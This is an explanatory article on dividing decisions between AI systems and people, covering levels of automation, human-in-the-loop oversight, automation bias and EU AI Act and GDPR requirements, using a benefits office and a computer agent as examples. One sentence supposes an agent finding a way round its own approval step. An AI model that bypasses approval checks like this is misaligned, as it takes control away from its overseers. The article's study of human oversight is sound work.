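# Dividing decisions between AI systems and people: autonomy, human controls and access for a wide range of users

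## What is being divided: decisions, operators and autonomy

Organisations and individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for decisions such as whether to pay a benefit, whom to interview for a job, and whether to send a message or spend money. Someone has to settle which of these decisions the system makes, which stay with people, and what those people must be able to see, change and stop. Engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1950s. They call it function allocation, which means assigning the parts of a task to people or machines, and they dealt with it in air traffic control, cockpits and industrial plants long before it arose in public offices and on home computers.

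A decision here is a choice between options that affects someone once it takes effect. Refusing a claim and deleting a file are both decisions. The machine's part in a decision can be simple. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

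### Two examples and the people in them

The first of two invented cases is a benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each claim with its supporting documents and recommends granting or refusing it, and the office then issues a decision. Most claims look alike, and a wrong refusal can leave a household without rent money.

The second case is an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. This one edits files, sends messages and makes purchases on its user's computer. If asked to arrange a trip, it might compare prices, write to a hotel, pay the deposit and file the receipt. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning points out that an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, more than anyone can review, but that reviewing none may sometimes be negligent.

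Five parties appear in both cases. The provider is the organisation that builds and supplies the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The law gives them different duties. The operator is the person who runs or directs the system in a given task. The overseer is assigned to watch the system's work and can correct or stop it. The fifth party is the person affected by the decision, who may never use the system and, as the EDPS notes, may not know it exists.

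| Party | Benefits office | Computer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that built the recommending system | The company that built the agent |
| Deployer | The office | The user's employer, if the agent runs at work; at home there is no such organisation |
| Operator | The caseworker handling the claim | The user |
| Overseer | The same caseworker, or a senior colleague | Usually the user |
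| Person affected | The claimant and the claimant's household | The user, and anyone who gets a message or shares the files |

The home user has three of these roles at once, with no training and no colleague to ask, while the caseworker at least has a supervisor.

Writers on the subject do not distinguish between "operator" and "overseer". The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one "human operator", but the person it describes is an overseer, who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The difference matters in an office where one person uses the tool to process claims and another has the authority to switch it off.

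### Recommending and deciding

According to the EDPS, deployers are wrong to assume that the caseworker decides just because the AI in the benefits office only recommends. Before the caseworker sees anything, the system has already determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. If the caseworker then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

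The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS asks the deployer to treat the system as if it were acting on its own and oversee it accordingly. It does not conclude that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision-maker.

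That seems a sensible default, though the Durham case is weaker evidence than it looks. An officer who reads the file and then agrees with a good tool leaves the same record as one who agrees without opening the file. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely at who is deciding, but it can't establish who is.

### Autonomy, capability and range of action

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its capability and its agency. Autonomy is the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without a user's involvement. Capability is how well it performs, for instance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Agency, or more plainly "range of action", is what it can do at all, which depends largely on its tools. People often call AI systems "more autonomous" when they mean that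 the systems have become more capable or have gained a wider range of action.

They contrast two agents to show that autonomy is separate from range of action. The first can only call a calculator, so its range of action is tiny, but its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations with nobody watching. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has a wide range of action and low autonomy. Capability is separate from both. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

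The provider of the agent on the user's computer can therefore adjust three things separately. It can swap in a better model, take away the payment tool, or leave the model and tools as they are and have the agent ask before every purchase. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe autonomy as "a deliberate design decision" for this reason, and sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

They accept that capability may influence autonomy. Few people would leave an agent alone with work it usually gets wrong. But they claim that a developer can hold capability and tools fixed and still choose how much the agent does without being asked. Showing that an agent can do a job is therefore never enough by itself to show that it should do the job alone.

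The definition refers to an agent's design, so it does not measure the autonomy of an agent that finds a way round its own approval step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. In their example, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised agent and becomes its user. When one agent calls another, user approval may therefore not mean that a person approved.

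### In the loop, on the loop and above it

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published in 2019, name three ways of keeping people in charge: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. In the benefits office, this could mean that a caseworker must sign each refusal letter before it goes out. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which restates the guidelines' approach, defines the term more loosely as the capability for human intervention in every decision. An office could meet that definition by providing an override button, even if nobody ever used it.

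With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The computer agent might rename and sort a thousand photographs while its user follows a running list of changes, ready to stop it.

Human-in-command means setting policy from above. The person does not follow single decisions but settles whether to use the system at all, for what work and within what limits, as when the head of the benefits office rules that the AI may handle housing claims but not disability claims. (Usage varies, and the term sometimes means nearly the reverse, a person actively involved in every decision.)

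An organisation can combine all three, and limited staff time usually forces it to. If reading a claim properly takes ten minutes, putting a person in the loop for all 10,000 claims takes almost 1,700 working hours a month. Watching from on the loop takes less time, but it only helps if the watcher can act before the harm is done or can undo it afterwards. A user can easily correct the name of a photograph, but no longer controls a message once the agent has sent it. The EDPS gives a similar reason for regarding oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential kind, which is that a person can still review the system's behaviour before its output takes effect. In a later checklist the EDPS (2026) advises fitting oversight to the context and the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones where it is lower.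 Following that advice, the office might put a caseworker in the loop for refusals and only on the loop for grants.

### Fitts's list

Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University made the first well-known attempt at a general answer when they advised the American board planning the country's future air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Chapanis and colleagues (1951) began with four possibilities for such a system: people might have no role, monitor automatic equipment, perform the critical functions while machinery did the rest, or keep doing most of the critical work with the help of better displays and computers.

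The group compared people with the machines of the day to choose between these roles. It judged that people were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night), recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts years later, reasoning from particular cases to a general principle, and exercising judgement. It judged that machines were better at fast and powerful responses, repetitive work, computation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. In one measurement of human speed available to the group, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft after they saw their instruments again.

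Later designers turned the comparison into a procedure, giving each function to whichever side does it better. This became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and colleagues had claimed less in 1951, calling their findings "a starting point" and warning that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. The warning was a good one, since they listed inferring general patterns from masses of data as a human strength, and machine-learning systems do roughly that.

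Updating the columns every year, however, would not make the procedure work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, collects the main complaints. The entries are too general and give no quantities. To use them, a designer needs data about the particular setting, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, observes that such data are mostly unavailable. The benefits office cannot tell from the general claim that people are better at judgement whether its own caseworkers, with forty files still to read on a Friday afternoon, judge housing claims better than the system it has bought.

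Whether a person or a machine is better at a task can also change during the day, because people tire and do worse under time pressure. Inagaki therefore argues that dividing the work means deciding who does what and when. He gives the example of an airliner, where the pilots usually steer and manage altitude themselves at take-off, often hand both jobs to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to assign each job permanently to the pilots or the automation would have four possible designs, none of them practical.

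The other problem is that the person and the computer have to work together. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, objects that giving each the tasks it does best ignores how the two fit together and how the person maintains skill and motivation. The EDPS calls the expectation that they will simply complement each other the "MABA-MABA trap", and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing assumed that an automatic system could adjust the aircraft's stabiliser while the pilots handled anything unusual. Pilots with inadequate training and little information about what the system was doing struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

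Inagaki reports that Sheridan advises dropping the contest between human and machine but keeping the facts about what each does well. That seems right. Those facts are a reasonable source of first guesses about who should do what, but it is a mistake to assign tasks from them alone.

### Automating whatever can be automated

The other old approach, leftover allocation, automates every function that engineers know how to automate and leaves people the rest, without comparing people and machines. A close relative, economic allocation, automates a function unless a person is cheaper. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA on flight-deck automation, Johnson credits leftover allocation with contributing to highly reliable systems, often with better fuel efficiency and more accurate navigation.

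Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so the person who takes over is out of practice when the process most needs an expert. Laboratory studies had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if a computer was installed because it decides better than people do, it is hard to see what standard a person could use to check it. Fitts and colleagues had said much of this in 1951. They thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert, and recommended that machines should, as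 a rule, monitor people.

Johnson adds a problem of responsibility. Pilots on modern flight decks "pick up" functions scattered across the cockpit, such as noticing anything abnormal and reformatting air traffic instructions for the flight computer. They also remain responsible for the outcomes of the automation's actions, even though authority has shifted to the automation and they sometimes lack the information or the means to judge those actions and step in.

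The half-hour limit may not apply to an office caseworker, who has something to do every few minutes rather than a still dial to watch, but the loss of skill probably does. Suppose the benefits office let its AI settle every claim it could process. Its caseworkers would see only the difficult claims, such as those where income records contradict the claimant's own statement or where nobody has documented the hardship. They would gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which they need to recognize an unusual one, while still being responsible for all 10,000 claims.

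Fitts's list would not help them, because most claims do not fit entirely in one column. The same claim can involve adding up the claimant's income, which is computation, and deciding whether a brother's monthly gift of cash counts as income, which may take judgement.

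## Breaking a decision into parts and assigning each part

An office that assigns "the decision" as a whole has to give the adding-up and the question about the brother's cash to the same party. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer division into four kinds of function that designers can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. One system can automate each of the four to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

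### The four stages

Gathering means bringing facts to whoever decides, and sometimes holding facts back. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the cockpit bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to perhaps 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew must decide whether to take off. Designers delay the alarm because giving a busy crew every fact can cause problems of its own.

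Analysis turns facts into something more useful, such as a laptop's prediction of how long its battery will last. Choosing means settling on one option, as an airliner's collision-avoidance system does when it calls out "climb, climb, climb". The pilots should begin climbing within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

A correct decision can still fail when it is carried out. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, rightly pulled up as soon as a warning sounded that they were too close to the ground. But they had forgotten that the speed brake was still out from their descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically at full thrust could have prevented the crash. The pilots would still have made the decision to climb.

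*Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same four stages to ordinary jobs and considers whether a system can do some or all of each stage without a person. It treats analysis and choice as a single step, in which an action is matched to a set of input conditions. This is a fair description of many machine-learning systems, which take in a claim and output "refuse" without showing the analysis separately from the choice. A benefits office that wants to assign the two stages separately may therefore have to ask the provider for a system that shows its income calculation as well as its recommendation.

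### The ten-step scale

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. Below is a shortened version of the original list, which Johnson reprints.

| Step | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out what the person has decided | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and need not follow the suggestion |
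| 4 | Selects one action | Does it or does not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report it | May never hear of it |
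| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | May never hear of it |

According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Step 5 puts a human in the loop, and step 6 is one way of putting a human on the loop. From step 7 up, the person learns of the action too late to prevent it and can at best undo it.

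Small changes in wording can affect which systems fit a step. In the simplified version that Inagaki uses, step 6 gives the person "a restricted time to veto", while the original gave plenty of time. A computer agent that shows a ten-second countdown before it pays for a hotel would fit the simplified wording, but hardly the original.

Each stage can be set at a different step of the scale. The same agent might collect hotel prices at step 7, suggest a hotel at step 3 and pay at step 5. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already divide work with it unevenly, making about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. The scale's wording fits choices and actions best, so it needs some adapting for gathering. A system that gathers at step 7 would list every document it collected or set aside, while at step 8 it would provide that list only if asked.

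### Testing a proposed division

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted their model to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer proposes a step for each stage and first asks what it would do to the people involved. There are four tests:

- **Workload:** how much mental effort the arrangement demands, and when.
- **Situation awareness:** whether the person still knows what is going on.
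- **Complacency:** whether the person stops checking because the machine is usually right.
- **Skill:** whether the person can still do the job after a year of not doing it.

If a proposal fails, the designer tries a different step. If it passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, then revises the proposal again.

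A stricter design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, permits automation only where performance improves "without reducing human involvement", situation awareness or the person's own performance. Read literally, the standard would rule out nearly all automation, since organisations usually automate to reduce human involvement.

Johnson complains that the 2000 model offers only rules of thumb for applying its tests, such as that automation can raise or lower workload depending on circumstances. His team instead simulated a pilot and an airliner's automation during the descent to an airport. The simulations covered four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, and included complications such as a late clearance to descend or an unexpected tailwind. The team counted the pilot's actions, the automation's interruptions, and the extra monitoring required when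 the automation did a job for which the pilot remained responsible. A benefits office is unlikely to build a simulator, but it could count the same things during a month's trial.

### One claim, stage by stage

Take a claim for help with rent from a woman who works part-time in a café. Her file holds payslips, a tenancy agreement and bank statements, and the statements show her brother's cash arriving each month. If the cash counts as income, she is over the limit. If it does not, she qualifies. The office might divide the work like this:

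| Stage | Who does it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Both: the AI reads the documents, and the caseworker asks the claimant about gaps | 7 for the documents |
| Analysing | Both: the AI does the sums, and the caseworker interprets the cash | 7 for the sums, 2 for the cash |
| Choosing | The AI for plain grants, the caseworker for refusals and unclear claims | 6 for grants, 2 for the rest |
| Carrying out | The AI for payments, both for refusal letters | 7 for payments, 5 for letters |

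The AI reads the documents because there are thousands of them and a caseworker can check any figure against the original in seconds. It cannot find what nobody wrote down, so a person telephones the claimant and asks what the cash is for. The AI does the sums for the reason Fitts and colleagues gave in 1951. It works out her entitlement under both readings of the cash, and the caseworker decides which reading is right, because that depends on the family's arrangement and on how the office's rules treat it.

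The split at the choosing stage depends on the harm an error can do. A claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her flat. A wrong grant loses the office money, and although it may recover some, reclaiming it from a poor household also does harm. The AI can therefore announce plain grants a day ahead and let them go through unless a caseworker objects, while a person decides every possible refusal. Payment is mechanical once someone has settled the claim, but a refusal letter has to give the claimant reasons she can contest, so the AI drafts it and the caseworker approves the text.

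Suppose the office had first proposed step 5 for all 10,000 claims, with a caseworker approving each recommendation. This would create too much work, and caseworkers would probably become complacent, since someone who approves thousands of correct grants will soon stop reading them. If caseworkers instead decided only the refusals and unclear claims, and there were 1,500 of these a month, the work would take 250 hours at ten minutes each. This revised plan would do less to maintain their skills, because they would no longer handle ordinary claims. The office could correct for that by giving them 100 ordinary claims a month to decide without the AI, which would take about 17 hours.

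Each stage needs checking because mistakes carry forward. If the AI gathers, analyses and chooses with 98% accuracy at each stage, and the errors are independent, it completes all three without error in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, of claims. That leaves nearly 600 claims a month with at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will not change the outcome, but a caseworker who checks only the last stage cannot find the ones that began in the first.

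### When the person chooses from what the AI has selected

On the plan above, the caseworker decides the café worker's claim at step 2, which is about as much human control as the scale offers. But the AI prepared the file that she reads. Suppose the file is forty pages long and the AI shows her a five-item summary, which lists the cash deposits first and labels them "undeclared income". Page 31 has a letter in which the brother calls the money a loan that his sister must repay, but the AI ranked the letter as unimportant. The caseworker had full formal power to grant the claim, but she refuses it because nothing in the summary gave her a reason to think that she should grant it.

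Even a caseworker who weighs all five items carefully will still reach the wrong answer, and automation bias makes the problem worse. Johnson describes operators who lack the knowledge or time to verify the automation's work as "cognitively railroaded" into following it. A low step for choosing is therefore weak evidence of human control when gathering and analysis are at step 8 or 9.

Some selection is unavoidable, and the silent fire bell shows that it can be a good idea. The bell's designers decided in advance to silence it in one known case, and a crew can learn that rule. But an AI that ranks each file afresh gives the caseworker no rule to learn, so she cannot tell what is missing.

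The office can reduce this problem and still keep the summary. The AI can list the documents it left out, link to the full file and label the deposits "cash, source not stated". It can also show more than one explanation for them. Inagaki places a system that presents several diagnoses, each with its degree of belief, at step 2 or 3, and one that presents only the most likely diagnosis at step 4. Here the explanations would be a gift, a loan and wages paid in cash, and seeing all three would give the caseworker a reason to phone and ask. If the extra reading takes five minutes per claim, it adds 125 hours a month across 1,500 claims. That is half as much again as the original estimate, and the office should budget for it before claiming that its caseworkers make the decisions.

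### The work that the split creates

Dividing a job creates tasks that don't exist when one person does all of it. Johnson distinguishes taskwork, which is the job itself, from teamwork, which is the communication and coordination between those who share it. Giving more taskwork to a machine can leave the person with more teamwork, often at the busiest moments.

Handover is the most obvious addition. In one of Inagaki's examples, pilots flying north have set up the computer for an automatic landing when a strong south wind forces air traffic control to switch them to the opposite end of the runway. That end has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach to it crosses mountains. The pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach themselves under time pressure, so they take over when the task is hardest. In the benefits office, an AI that stops work on a claim halfway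 should pass on what it has checked, what it has not, and when the claim is due.

Someone also has to decide when a handover happens. Inagaki notes that letting the computer decide may conflict with the principle that people keep final authority over automation. In an office the conflict seems manageable, because the AI can pass any claim to a caseworker and a caseworker can take over any claim, but the AI cannot take a claim back from a caseworker.

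Monitoring includes watching for conditions the designers did not plan for, since automation that works well in expected conditions can fail abruptly outside them. If the rent limits change in April and the AI keeps applying the March figures, each claim will look normal to the caseworker who handles it. The office needs a named person responsible for knowing about the change and testing the system before the new limits take effect.

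Inagaki recounts how researchers on a US Air Force project in the 1970s found that the pilot and the computer could choose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. When the caseworker and the system disagree, the office can rule that the caseworker's decision stands and ask for a one-line explanation. A senior colleague should read a batch of these explanations each month, because either the caseworker or the system may be wrong.

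Interruptions can also cause mistakes. Johnson cites research in which pilots interrupted partway through a checklist tended to skip a step or abandon the rest. An agent that stops its user every few minutes with a question may cause similar mistakes in the user's writing, and it could often save its questions and ask them together.

All of this takes time that a provider may leave out of its estimate of savings. If checking the figures the AI extracted takes two minutes a claim, the office spends 333 hours a month on a new task. Agreeing the arrangements in advance may reduce the burden. Johnson reports that Miller and Parasuraman improved the performance of a team of people and automation with a "playbook" of ready-made divisions of work, from which the person picks one to suit the situation.

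### Does automation replace a piece of the work or change all of it?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the practice of deciding which tasks go to people and which go to machines. They argue that it treats automation as a substitute, as if a designer could replace one part of a person's work with a machine and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, the real effects are qualitative, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

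The benefits office could easily lose useful work by accident, because no one assigns work that isn't on the list of stages. A caseworker who used to read bank statements for income might also have noticed that a claimant had bought no heating fuel since November, and told her about a grant. Once the AI extracts the income, nobody reads the statements, so nobody notices that she may need help.

Parasuraman and colleagues had granted much of this two years earlier. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and for that reason they made its effects on people their main test. The charge that they ignored the change is therefore wrong, but their tests may still miss it. An office could score well on workload, awareness, complacency and skill even if nobody there mentions the heating grant any more.

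Dekker and Woods pose a question but don't give the office a way to decide who signs the refusal letters. The stages are useful for a first draft of the division. To find out what the draft has missed, the office has to ask its caseworkers what else they were doing while they read the statements, ideally before it takes that work away from them.

### Do the levels predict anything?

Specialists also dispute the scale itself. The engineer David Kaber opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with a critical defence of levels of automation, and other specialists replied. The sharpest reply was Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2017). In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they had found levels-of-automation models of little use for predicting how people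 would perform.

Jamieson and Skraaning draw their main evidence from a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation did predict performance. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. They calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, which runs from −1 (performance always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises). For routine performance of the main task, the correlation was −0.82 among military personnel, +1 among airline pilots, and zero in the other three studies. In the nuclear experiment, the operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, although the usual fear is that it falls.

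There are only five studies, and the ranking depends on statistical significance, so a zero may mean only that a small experiment failed to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method. Still, a designer can't use these results to predict whether moving skilled staff from step 4 to step 6 will help. Anyone who offers the scale as a predictor for complex work should have better evidence.

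Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for American aviation regulators on airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. Several concluded that automation did not fall into ordered levels, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. These airlines now let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the idea of levels asked whether anyone present found it useful, and nobody said yes.

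Kaber accepts that the experiments conflict. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he keeps the levels because they are "handy" and because designers should not discard the best tool they have before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that waiting for a replacement delays the search for one. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level, as a basis for finer frameworks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped to create, and argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

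Sheridan makes more modest claims for the scale than its defenders do. He notes in his book that the scale in the 1978 paper was never meant as guidance for design. In his comment for the special issue, quoted in EE World, he doubts that dividing functions between people and automation can become a science. He expects the design of large systems to keep depending mostly on "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

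The critics are right about prediction, but a benefits office can still use the scale to describe how it divides its decisions. Giving each stage its own step partly avoids the airlines' difficulty, because the office doesn't have to place a whole system on a single step. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this and object that it produces only descriptions of unique situations, with no general predictions for designers to use. That is a serious failing in a scientific theory, but it matters little to an office that is dividing only its own claims. The provider can tell what to build, and the caseworkers what they will be doing, from a description such as "step 6 for grants, step 2 for refusals". The office will have to try the arrangement to find out whether the caseworkers do their part well.

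## Where the law requires a person to be involved

The benefits office assigned a caseworker to every possible refusal because a wrong refusal does the most harm. The law may also require a person to be involved in these cases. The office needs to check this before it compares the AI system's decisions with those of caseworkers, because it cannot remove a legally required person even if the AI system does well.

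To find the legal minimum, the office can start with how the decision affects the person, because data protection law has special rules for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It then checks whether the system's purpose is on the EU's list of high-risk uses of AI. Finally, it checks when each rule takes effect, because some already apply to the office and others won't until December 2027 or later. The statute that created the benefit may add its own requirements.

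The office has to comply with the two EU laws that matter most here. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it runs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, restricts decisions about individuals made without human involvement.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or are such products themselves. Others are high-risk because their purpose is among the uses listed, across eight areas, in Annex III of the Act. Examples in a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The office's system is therefore high-risk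 unless it qualifies for an exemption.

Having a caseworker approve every recommendation would not change this. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), classification depends only on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and adding a person at the end of the process does not change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

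A provider can claim an exemption if the system does not materially influence the outcome of the decision. It must show that the system does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a person's finished work, detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, or preparing for a later assessment. The provider judges this for itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The degree of human involvement is relevant only where it helps to show how limited the system's job is.

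The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its example of a visa office, a system that turns scanned documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify, but not if it hid documents, ranked them by merit or labelled some as less useful, which is roughly what the AI summary did to the brother's letter in the café worker's file. A system that shows a caseworker the legal provisions on a benefit could also qualify because it does not evaluate the case, but one that recommends a refusal could not.

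A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by dividing the system into modules that each seem minor. The European Commission treats components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it takes the same approach to agents that work together. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption at all. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting claimants by age need not count as profiling, but estimating how likely a claimant is to be hiding income almost certainly would.

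These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Adoption is planned for the end of the year, according to a software vendor's article, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its companion document on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). But the Act itself ties high-risk status to a system's intended use, so an office would be unwise to plan on a reversal.

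### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, and can specify others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider might build in a button that suspends all refusals, and tell the office to have a second caseworker read a sample of them.

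Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column below shows what each could mean in the benefits office.

| The overseer must be able to | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The caseworker knows that the AI misreads handwritten tenancy agreements, and can see if refusals suddenly double |
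| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training and her screen both remind her that a recommendation may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "82%" is the chance that a claim is invalid or the share of documents that the AI could read |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a claim that the AI would refuse, and undo a refusal that has already gone out |
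| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | She can stop a run without losing the half-finished claims |

These duties are mostly to make human oversight possible, so a system may comply even if nobody ever uses its override button. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It can be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene, an arrangement known as a "human on the loop".

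The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium camera matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such staff members would each have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away.

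EU or national lawmakers can waive this double check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the fields where a mistake does the most harm, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26(2) places the matching duty on the deployer. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. This goes further than the Act's general provision on staff AI literacy, which does not guarantee any particular level. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. A caseworker who is able to override the system still has little authority if a manager queries every override.

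### When the AI Act's duties begin

Neither article binds the office yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules normally apply to a system that reaches the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, Legal 500 notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An office that started using a system in 2027 and left its design unchanged could therefore run it until August 2030 before Article 14 applied.

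Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. A system built to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one such standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties.

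### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself include suitable safeguards.

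Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a token human approval. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information because it regarded the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only passed information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

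The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. The agency would not owe the applicant an explanation of an automated decision, even though it could explain the score, and the lender, which takes the formal decision, usually cannot explain it.

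The Court did not set a threshold for how heavily someone must rely on a score before it becomes a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, so the ruling clearly covers that degree of reliance. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a lender that follows the score in seven cases out of ten.

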